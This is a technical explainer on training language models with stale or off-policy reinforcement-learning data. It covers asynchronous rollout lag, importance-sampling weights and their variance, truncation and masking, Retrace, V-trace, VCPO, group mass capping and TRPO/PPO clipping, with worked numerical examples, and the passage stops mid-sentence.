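# Training AI on stale or mixed-source feedback: off-policy correction, stability and oversight

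## How training feedback becomes stale or mixed

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model on scores for attempts at a task, instead of on examples of how to do it. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to improve the model's mathematics, programming, tool use and manner in conversation. The theory behind the method assumes that the attempts come from the exact version of the model that is about to be trained. In practice, they often come from an older version, a different model or a person, and researchers call such attempts *off-policy* data. The scores may also come from a judge that developers built on even older material. Training on off-policy data can slow learning or make it collapse, but developers use it on a very large scale because generating fresh attempts takes so much computing time.

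### One training step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A model that assigns probabilities this way is called a *policy*. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), describes training as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating.

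If the prompt is an algebra problem, the policy writes a complete answer, including its reasoning, called a *rollout*. For a model that uses tools, the rollout also includes each tool call and its result. A checker compares the final line with the known solution and gives a *reward* of 1 or 0. For qualities that can't be checked this way, such as tone, developers can train a *reward model* on human or AI comparisons and use it to score outputs. Software then converts the reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the answer scored than expected on that prompt. The update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers.

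GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes the expected score from a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though it took as much compute to generate as any other.

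The same correct answer would have scored only +0.58 in a group where three of the four were right. So if an older, weaker version of the model wrote the group's answers, a correct one scores higher than it would among the current model's answers.

### Why it matters who wrote the data

The update follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $A$ for the advantage and $J$ for the average reward. Then

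$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and its subscript shows that the average is over answers sampled from the *current policy*, the version of the model that the update will change.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the formula in a few lines. The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's reward times its probability. Changing the model's weights changes only the probabilities. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of the sum is also an average over the model's own answers, which a computer can estimate by sampling some of them. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer from the reward leaves this average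 unchanged, so the advantage can replace the raw reward.

Researchers call whatever produced a piece of data its *behaviour policy*. If that differs from the current policy, the same formula gives the wrong gradient. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, one right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), and the model a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of the right answer. An older version answered correctly 50% of the time, and the current version does so 90% of the time. On the current version's own answers, the gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. On the old version's answers, with advantages measured from the old average score of 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That result doesn't depend on the current 90% at all and is the correct gradient only for the old version. In this example the gradient is nearly three times too large but still has the right direction. In a real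 model, where all prompts share billions of weights, the direction can be wrong too.

Researchers usually measure how far apart two policies are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\log P(y)-\log Q(y)]$, the average difference in log-probability over outputs sampled from $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $P$ produces more outputs that are unlikely under $Q$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

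### How an answer falls behind

In a synchronous system, writing and training take turns, and writing usually takes most of the time. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of sixteen open-source training libraries, gives a typical case in which a model with 32 billion parameters writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and each answer is 32,000 tokens long. Writing this single batch takes about 3.7 hours on one H100 GPU and about 28 minutes on eight. In earlier measurements collected by Gholipour and colleagues, writing took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of a synchronous step. In their own measurements, on production traces with shorter answers, it took 49% and 58%. Extra hardware does not always close the gap. In a coding-agent experiment in *PEARL* (2026), writing took 81.8% of the running time even though it had four times as many GPUs as training.

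Uneven answer lengths make this worse. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the 99th-percentile answer was more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public mathematics dataset and in production at the Chinese company Meituan. A synchronous system waits for the last answer while most of its chips sit idle. Adding chips does little to shorten the wait, because a model writes each answer one token at a time.

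Asynchronous systems remove the wait by giving the two jobs separate GPUs. The generators write continuously and put finished answers in a pool. The trainer draws batches from the pool, updates the weights and periodically sends the new weights to the generators. This creates *lag*, the number of updates between the version that wrote a rollout and the version being trained on it. Data with lag is *stale*. In the following timeline, the generators start a batch of answers with version 10 of the model, and one of the problems is hard.

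| Trainer's version | Short answers | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Generators start and finish them | Generators start it |
| 11 | Trainer uses them, at a lag of 1 | In progress |
| 12 | Generators write new ones with newer weights | In progress |
| 13 | Trainer uses some of the new ones | Finished; enters the pool |
| 14 | Trainer uses more of them | Waits in the pool |
| 15 | Newer ones keep arriving | Trainer uses it, at a lag of 5 |

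*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits such a lag into the part that builds up while an answer is being written (3 in this example) and the part that builds up while it waits in the pool (2). The waiting lag comes from a backlog, which engineers can clear. The writing lag comes largely from the answer's length, so a rule that discards the stalest answers may discard the hard problems.

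The timeline assumes that version 10 wrote the whole long answer. This is how DORA works: the version that starts an answer also finishes it, while other versions run alongside. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how AReaL, another asynchronous system, interrupts an answer when new weights arrive and resumes it with the newer version. If version 10 wrote the first half of the answer and version 12 the second, the halves have lags of 5 and 3 at version 15, which average to 4 even though no single version wrote the whole answer.

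A system can also drop answers that take too long. Hu and colleagues object that this discards the most instructive reasoning and biases the remaining data towards short answers. A similar bias can arise even when nothing is dropped, because short answers finish first when an asynchronous run starts. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a trainer that takes answers in order of arrival risks picking up a false link between length and reward.

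Developers accept these problems because asynchronous training can be much faster. DORA processed up to 2.12 times as much work as a synchronous system in the same time, and the model learned equally well. *GLM-5* (2026) cites idle GPUs as the reason for asynchronous training on agent tasks. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) handled more than 80 million rollouts over twelve production jobs, with up to 8,576 GPUs for generating rollouts and 1,920 for training. However, when Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model under different upper limits on lag, looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight updates.

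### Five ways data stops being on-policy

Lag is the best-known way for data to go off-policy. There are four others, and some of them affect systems that never run asynchronously.

Even a synchronous system trains on stale data when it reuses a batch. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch because rollouts take a lot of compute. Only the first step is on-policy. By the fourth, the weights have changed three times since the model wrote the answers.

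*Engine mismatch* arises when developers generate text with one program, tuned for speed, and compute updates with another. Even with the same weights and text, the two programs produce slightly different token probabilities because they do the arithmetic differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even rollouts with zero lag are therefore off-policy for the training program. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) distinguishes this noise from the drift caused by reusing a batch, and argues that the standard limits on drift do not fix the mismatch.

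The mismatch is small per token. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measures numerical differences, low-precision arithmetic and lag on one scale, the KL divergence per token, and reports 0.0008 nats (units of natural logarithm) for an unmodified generation program. But these divergences add up across tokens, so at that rate a 10,000-token answer accumulates about 8 nats, a large divergence.

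Developers also train on text that other models or people wrote, such as worked solutions. Lambert notes that a fixed set of outside examples can be arbitrarily far from anything the model currently produces. A stale rollout comes from an earlier version of the current model, which can record each token's probability as it generates the text. Human-written text has no recorded probabilities, so nobody can compute an exact importance ratio, which is the probability of an output under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Whether a model wrote its own training text also seems to affect what it forgets. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than imitation of fixed examples did, and the whole difference came from training on the model's own outputs.

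Finally, a judge can be out of date even when the outputs it scores are current. Developers train a reward model on comparisons between outputs that exist at the time, but the policy then changes. Lambert gives the example of a length limit that keeps cutting off the policy's answers. The truncated answers fall outside the reward model's training data, and its scores become unpredictable.

Feedback can be stale because the output is old or because the judgment is based on old data. Suppose version 10 of a model wrote an algebra answer that the trainer uses to update version 15. The checker's verdict is still valid, since the equation has the same solution, but the current model may now rarely write such an answer, so the update is largely wasted. Now suppose version 15 has just written a customer-service reply, which is scored by a reward model trained only on comparisons between version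 1's curt replies. The score is doubtful because none of those comparisons separated a thorough reply from a padded one. New rollouts would fix the algebra problem but not the customer-service one.

Researchers have five main responses. They can reweight old data to correct for its origin, limit how far each update moves the model, or learn estimates of future reward from old data against targets that change slowly. They can also choose objectives that do not need fresh data, or remove the mismatch at its source by using fresher rollouts and making the generation and training programs agree exactly. Researchers disagree about how much lag training tolerates. Li and colleagues filter answers by their lag, whereas Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that the largest safe learning rate is roughly proportional to how often weights are transferred,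 so a limit on lag alone does little to determine whether training is stable. Researchers also disagree about whether reward models and preference data need refreshing as the policy changes, and about how to combine several sources. The origin of training data also matters for oversight, because lie detectors and honesty training may depend on the model's own outputs, and developers may not have the records to tell what feedback a model received.

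## Reweighting old data with importance sampling

Importance sampling is a statistical technique for estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. In reinforcement learning, it lets a trainer use an old policy's outputs to estimate the gradient for the current one. Each output is weighted by its importance ratio, so outputs that are more likely under the current policy than under the old one count for more. With exact weights, the estimate is right on average no matter how old the outputs are, but its noise grows very quickly with output length. Most research on the method concerns how much bias to accept to reduce this noise.

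### Why the weights work

Write $\mu$ for the behaviour policy, $\pi$ for the current policy and $f(y)$ for anything a trainer wants to average over outputs, such as the reward or an output's contribution to the gradient. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\sum_y \pi(y)f(y)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)f(y)],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $\mu(y)$, which leaves the value unchanged. Li and Liu (2025) use this argument in a series of online notes to show that the weighted policy gradient is unbiased, meaning it has no error on average. The only condition is that $\mu$ must give some probability to every output that $\pi$ can produce, because weighting cannot make up for outputs the old policy never produces.

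Suppose a task has two possible answers, A and B, where A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The behaviour policy picks A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current policy picks each half the time. Ten typical old answers contain eight As and two Bs, so their unweighted average reward is 0.8, but the current policy's true average is 0.5. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B, so the weighted average is (8 × 0.625 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 × 0)/10 = 0.5.

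Weights fix gradients in the same way. In the earlier example of a model that had improved from 50% to 90% correct, unweighted old answers gave a gradient of 0.25 instead of 0.09. If the right answers are weighted by 1.8 and the wrong ones by 0.2, each group contributes 0.045, which adds up to the correct 0.09.

*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary asynchronous gradient descent, in which a gradient may arrive after the model has changed and is then correct only for an earlier version. A stale rollout weighted by its full importance ratio still gives, on average, the gradient for the current version. Lag does harm by making these ratios vary more.

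The trainer computes the weight by running the old text through the current model and dividing the new token probabilities by the ones recorded during generation. Because each token has its own recorded probability, a batch can mix outputs from many versions of the model, and one version can finish an answer that another started. In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library, Li (2025) warns programmers that the software must treat the weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the gradient gains an extra term for how the weight changes, and training optimises the wrong objective.

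### Effective sample size

In the A/B example, the two Bs carry half of the total weight. A batch that happened to contain one B or three would give a noticeably different estimate. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10^2}{8\times0.625^2+2\times2.5^2}=\frac{100}{15.625}=6.4$$

The ten old answers are worth about 6.4 fresh ones, so the effective sample size is about 64% of the actual one. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that the variance of a weighted gradient is roughly the variance of a single sample divided by the effective sample size, if the weights and gradients are only weakly correlated. Effective sample size does not depend on rewards, so an output with a huge weight and an advantage of zero lowers it without adding any noise to the gradient.

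For large batches, the effective share of the data is one divided by the average squared weight (the second moment). Here the second moment is 1.5625, so the effective share is 1/1.5625, or 64%.

The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios of its tokens, and so the second moments multiply too if the token ratios are independent. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give the resulting variance for an output of $T$ tokens:

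$$\mathrm{Var}(w)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\chi_t^2)-1$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi_t^2$ is the variance of the ratio at token $t$. If the ratio's second moment is 1.01 at every token, the second moment for a 1,000-token output is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. A trainer would then need about 21,000 old outputs to learn as much as from one fresh output. This calculation assumes that token ratios are independent, which they are not in real text, so the figure illustrates how fast the noise grows and is not a forecast.

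Engine mismatch alone can make the importance weights of long sequences too variable. For small differences, the variance of a token's ratio is about twice the KL divergence. Researchers measured a divergence of 0.0008 nats per token for an unmodified generation program, which implies a second moment of about 1.0016 for each token's ratio. Over 1,000 tokens, the second moment compounds to about 5, which is tolerable, but over 10,000 it reaches about 9 million.

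The average weight is always 1, but hardly any long output has a weight near 1. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, the median weight in the 1,000-token example is about 0.007. Nearly every output contributes almost nothing, and occasionally one output outweighs the rest of the batch. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the ratios can span several orders of magnitude on long agent tasks.

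### One weight per output or one per token

A trainer can avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio. With $r_t$ for the ratio of token $y_t$, the gradient estimate for one output becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. No weight grows with length, but the estimate is now biased. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) locates the bias precisely: token-level weights correct the model's choice at each point in a stored text, but not how often the model would have reached that point. Suppose A and B are first tokens, and another token follows each. Token-level weights correct the probabilities of the second token after A and after B. But 80% of the second tokens in the batch still follow A, whereas under the current policy only half would.

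According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, sequence-level and token-level weights are both unbiased, but for different objectives. Sequence-level weights, one per output, give the gradient of the current policy's true average reward. Token-level weights give the gradient of a substitute objective that uses the current policy's choices on texts generated by the old policy.

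Li and Liu give upper bounds on bias and variance. For token-level weights, the bias is $O(T^2\Delta_{\max})$, where $T$ is the output's length and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the policies at any token, so it grows at most quadratically with length. Sequence-level weights have no bias, but the bound on their variance, $O((1+\bar\chi^2_{\max})^T)$, grows exponentially with length. Both bounds treat every token as if the policies diverged there as much as they do at the worst token. Both also omit constants that depend on the size of the rewards, so the rewards must be bounded. To analyze how bias and variance slow training, Li and Liu also assume that the objective is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes only gradually with the model's parameters.

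These worst-case limits can be far too loose to use. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider rewards between 0 and 1, an output of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. The classical limit on the error is 1,677, which is useless when the largest possible reward is 1. Their own tighter limits are 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the two policies. Even 4.1 is too high to guarantee that an update helps. Training with token-level weights may still work, but the theory can't rule out failure.

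Li and Liu consider the token-level bias tolerable when the policies differ only because of recent updates, which the training algorithm can keep small, but not when larger differences come from several sources at once, such as mismatched software. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, also say the token-level method depends on small differences, but they use it as the basis for stable training. They describe it as a first-order approximation to the sequence-level objective. In effect, it replaces the product of the ratios with 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. For 100 tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each, the approximation gives 1.10 and the product is 1.105. For 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.005 each, the approximation gives 6 and the product is 147.

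Zhang and colleagues propose an intermediate approach that weights each token by the product of the ratios up to and including it. Later tokens don't affect whether the current policy would have reached that token, so their ratios add only noise. When the policies are close, the full product has about ten times the variance of the partial product at token 100 of 1,000. The two products are identical at the last token, so the method doesn't reduce variance at the end of a long answer.

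| Weight on token $t$ | What it corrects | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ratio | The choice of this token | Grows with length and divergence | Low |
| Product of ratios up to $t$ | This token and the text before it | None, if the advantage depends only on the text so far | Grows along the output |
| Product of all ratios | The whole output | None | Exponential in length |

Zhang and colleagues prove that their weights are unbiased under the condition in the middle row, that the advantage depends only on the text so far. In their experiments, however, every token gets an advantage computed from the final reward, as in GRPO. That reward depends on later tokens that the old policy wrote, so some bias returns. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with Python, and the method, combined with limits on the ratios that widen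 along the output, still had a higher average score than GRPO and one other method.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an action. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs*, an online essay, distinguishes treating the whole answer as one action from treating each token as an action, and attributes much of the confusion to mixing up the two. Its author at first found the sequence-level view more convincing but later came to favor the token-level view.

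### Truncation and masking

Developers who keep the sequence-level weight usually limit it. *Truncation* replaces any weight above a cap with the cap itself. *Masking* drops any output whose weight is above the cap. With a cap of 2 in the A/B example, truncation lowers B's weight from 2.5 to 2 and masking lowers it to 0. The table gives the results for the same ten answers and for the opposite case, in which only B earns the reward. The correct average is 0.5 in both cases.

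| Treatment | Weight of A | Weight of B | Average if only A earns 1 | Average if only B earns 1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Full weights | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Truncation at 2 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Masking above 2 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |

When only A earns a reward, the bias does not show, because the lost weight belonged to answers that scored zero. It appears if the trainer rescales the weights to average 1, an option in verl. Truncation then gives an estimate of 0.56 and masking gives 1.0. When only B earns the reward, the bias appears even without rescaling. Truncation undercounts the outputs that the current policy favours most relative to the old one, and masking ignores them.

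A high effective sample size can be misleading. Of the three treatments that use weights, masking has the highest effective sample size (last column) but also the largest bias.

Li lists typical caps of 2 to 10 for whole outputs and 1.5 to 5 for single tokens. Li recommends truncation when the data is clean and the mismatch moderate, and masking when outputs with extreme weights are likely to be garbage. Li also calls truncated sequence-level weights "unbiased", which is true only when no weight reaches the cap. Li and Liu claim more carefully that truncation balances bias and variance better than either uncapped sequence-level weights or token-level ones. Developers also use truncated weights to correct for engine mismatch. PPO, a standard training algorithm, clips the same ratios, but does so to limit how far each update moves the model.

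Any fixed cap on the product of per-token ratios affects long answers more than short ones. Li calls this the length trap and gives the example of a ratio of 1.1 per token, which multiplies to 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100. A filter would keep the short answer and reject the long one, even though the policies differ equally on every token. The example overstates upward drift, because the product must average 1 over the old policy's own outputs. For long answers, most products fall towards zero and a few rise far above the cap. A model trained this way may still learn mainly from short answers. One remedy is to filter by the geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product, which measures the typical ratio per token and does not grow with length. It works for choosing which outputs to keep, but it is not the importance ratio, so using it as a weight would not give the correct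 average.

*Trust Region Masking* uses a stricter test, dropping an entire output if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that removing only that token would leave the two policies just as far apart, and that the error accumulates over the whole output. But longer outputs have more tokens that could exceed the threshold, so this rule too can bias training towards short answers.

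### Retrace and V-trace

Capped ratios are older than language-model training. Researchers developed them for value functions, which predict the total future reward from a given situation. A trainer improves a value function by computing a prediction error at each step, which is the reward received plus the predicted value of what comes next, minus the original prediction. A multi-step method also passes later errors back to earlier predictions, so that the effect of a distant reward spreads quickly. If another policy chose the actions in between, the trainer has to reduce or reweight the errors it passes back. Full importance ratios do this correctly, but they greatly increase the variance.

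Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, introduced Retrace, which multiplies an error by the following coefficient for each step it travels back:

$$c_s=\lambda\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi(a_s\mid x_s)}{\mu(a_s\mid x_s)}\right)$$

Here $a_s$ is the action taken in situation $x_s$, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. No coefficient exceeds 1, so their product never does either. When the two policies agree, every ratio is 1 and Retrace uses the full length of the record. An older method, tree-backup, multiplied by the current policy's probability of the action instead. With two equally likely actions, that halves an error at each step, leaving about 0.1% of it after ten steps, even when the data is fully on-policy. Another earlier method used $\lambda$ alone, and its guarantees held only when the two policies were close.

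Munos and colleagues proved that, in problems with a finite number of situations, Retrace converges to the current policy's values whatever the behaviour policy was. Unlike truncating sequence-level weights, this cap adds no bias to the final result, because once the value function is correct, each prediction error averages zero, and a smaller coefficient leaves that average at zero. The cap affects only how fast the values converge. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that the cap of 1 prevents an exponentially large factor in the variance.

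DeepMind adapted the idea for IMPALA, a system in which many copies of an agent play games while a central learner updates the policy. The copies can be several updates behind. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, correct for this with V-trace, which needs a value only for each situation, whereas Retrace needs one for each action in it. For a record of $n$ steps, the target is

$$v_s=V(x_s)+\sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1}\gamma^{t-s}\Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1}c_i\Big)\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\big)$$

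$$\rho_t=\min\!\left(\bar\rho,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid x_t)}\right),\qquad c_i=\min\!\left(\bar c,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\right)$$

where $V$ is the current value estimate, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The cap $\bar\rho$ determines which policy's values the function learns. That policy's probabilities are proportional to $\min(\bar\rho\mu,\pi)$, so it lies between the old policy and the current one. In the A/B example, it picks A 50% of the time with no cap (the same as the current policy), 56% with a cap of 2, 71% with a cap of 1, and 80% with a cap close to zero (the same as the old policy). With a cap of 2, the learned value is therefore 0.56, the same as for truncated weights after rescaling. The cap $\bar c$ controls how strongly later errors affect earlier predictions, which changes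 the speed and variance of learning but not the final values.

With V-trace, IMPALA processed 250,000 game frames a second, over 30 times as many as a single-machine version of an earlier algorithm. Methods such as GRPO have no value function, so they can use V-trace's cap on the importance sampling ratio, but Retrace's convergence guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Smaller steps when few outputs count

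Huang and colleagues examined sequence-level weights just before training collapses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a lag of 10 and truncated the weights at 8, which had delayed collapse longest of the truncation and masking settings they tried. The effective sample size fell first. Then the KL divergence between the generating and training policies rose sharply, and reward and test accuracy dropped abruptly. The conference summary of *Stable Asynchrony* calls effective sample size a reliable leading indicator of collapse.

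Their method, VCPO (variance controlled policy optimization), keeps the cap of 8 and makes two changes. It ties the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to the effective share of the batch:

$$\eta_{\text{new}}=\eta\,\sqrt{s_{\text{off}}/s_{\text{on}}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the normal learning rate, $\eta_{\text{new}}$ is the adjusted one, $s_{\text{off}}$ is the effective sample size divided by the batch size, and $s_{\text{on}}$ is the same share measured at the start of an on-policy run. If the on-policy share is 1, an off-policy share of 64% reduces the learning rate to 80% of normal, and a share of 4% reduces it to 20%. The square root follows a rule of thumb for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. VCPO computes the share from the uncapped weights, which avoids the overestimates that capping produces.

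The other change is to the baseline that the trainer subtracts from each reward. VCPO uses the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b^\star=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and $\lVert g_i\rVert$ is the size of the gradient of its log-probability. In the A/B example, the baseline is 0.2, far below the plain average of 0.8, because the two heavily weighted Bs cause most of the noise and both earned 0. Computing it naively would double the time for the backward pass, the stage that calculates gradients. Huang and colleagues found a way to do it in one pass, which made each training step 19% slower and used 14% more memory.

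| Test | Lag | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU hours | VCPO GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

VCPO matched synchronous training in all three tests and used far less compute. The 2.5-fold compute saving on AIME is partly due to a shorter run (220 steps against 300), and the saving per step was about 1.8-fold. On grade-school mathematics with a smaller model and a lag of 12, training with truncation or masking eventually collapsed, while training with VCPO stayed stable. A 7-billion-parameter model remained stable even at a lag of 128. Huang and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts and are more prone to mismatch. Their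 results also don't isolate noise as the cause of collapse, because lowering the learning rate also slows the drift between the generating and training policies.

### Capping the group instead of the output

He and colleagues object to capping each output separately. Their alternative, GMC-GRPO (for "group mass capping"), computes the full ratio of each answer to a prompt, then averages the ratios across the group. If the average exceeds a cap of $1+\epsilon$, the method shrinks all the ratios by the same factor so that their average equals the cap. This preserves the relative weights of the answers and the direction of the group's gradient.

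Ratios average 1 under the behaviour policy, so the larger the group, the closer its average should be to 1 and the less often a cap on that average takes effect. In the A/B example with a cap of 2, truncating each answer separately cuts every B from 2.5 to 2. This lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.9, whether the group has ten answers or ten thousand. A cap of 2 on the average of ten answers takes effect only if at least eight are Bs, which happens in fewer than one group in 10,000. Larger groups therefore remove the bias caused by the group cap but not the bias caused by the individual cap.

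He and colleagues also derived upper bounds on how much lag slows convergence. When $\epsilon$ is small, the part of the bound that depends on lag grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ with a group cap and as $1/\epsilon^4$ for TIC-GRPO, an earlier method that masks every answer whose ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the system doesn't select rollouts by how long they took, so it doesn't cover systems that discard answers above a maximum lag.

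In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a fixed lag of 128, GMC-GRPO reached 59.03% on MATH500, compared with 55.41% for TIC-GRPO and 35.33% for ordinary GRPO. Without lag, all three scored about the same. He and colleagues then simulated a system in which longer answers arrive later, with an average lag of about 160 updates for the smallest model and 140 for the others. The table gives accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with several answers sampled per question.

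| Qwen3 model | GRPO | VCPO | TIC-GRPO | GMC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 21.6% | 38.8% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| 4 billion | 28.0% | 33.6% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 36.1% | 43.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% |

When each model gave only its single most likely answer, GMC-GRPO's lead over TIC-GRPO nearly vanished at 8 billion parameters and reversed at 4 billion, where TIC-GRPO scored 61.5% and GMC-GRPO 60.6%. VCPO did much worse here than in its own evaluation, but the two evaluations used different models, tasks and lags, and developers of a competing method ran this one.

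Large groups have this advantage only if the two policies give similar probabilities to the sampled answers, as He and colleagues state. Long outputs make this condition harder to meet. With a second moment of 21,000, as in the 1,000-token example, a group would need tens of thousands of answers before its average ratio settled near 1, but trainers commonly sample eight or sixteen. Shrinking all the ratios by the same factor also leaves the group's effective sample size unchanged. An answer that outweighs the others before the cap still does so afterwards, so the cap makes the update smaller without adding any information to it.

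## Limiting each update with clipped objectives

A clipped objective, used in both PPO and GRPO, limits how far one round of training can move a model away from a recent version of itself. The rationale is that if the policy in training stays close to the one that generated the data, the probability ratios between them stay near 1 and even biased token-level weights do little harm. However, clipping does not make old data representative of the current policy, and the standard form works badly on stale data.

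### From TRPO to PPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, calculated how much harm a move of a given size can do. They start from a substitute objective, $L_{\text{old}}(\pi)$, which estimates a new policy's reward on the assumption that it will reach the same situations as the old one. Token-level weights take the same shortcut. The estimate is exact for an infinitely small step and gets worse as the step grows. Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

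$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is a policy's true average reward, $s$ is a situation, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the policy's current reward. A trainer that maximises the right-hand side therefore never makes the policy worse, as long as it knows the advantages exactly.

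The penalty is too severe to use. With a discount of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 would give a penalty of about four times that advantage. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises $L_{\text{old}}$ under a fixed limit on the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*. TRPO lacks the strict guarantee because it limits the average divergence rather than the largest, and because developers choose the limit by hand.

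TRPO is also complicated to run, since each update requires solving a constrained optimisation problem. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, moved the limit into the objective itself, so that ordinary gradient steps could handle it:

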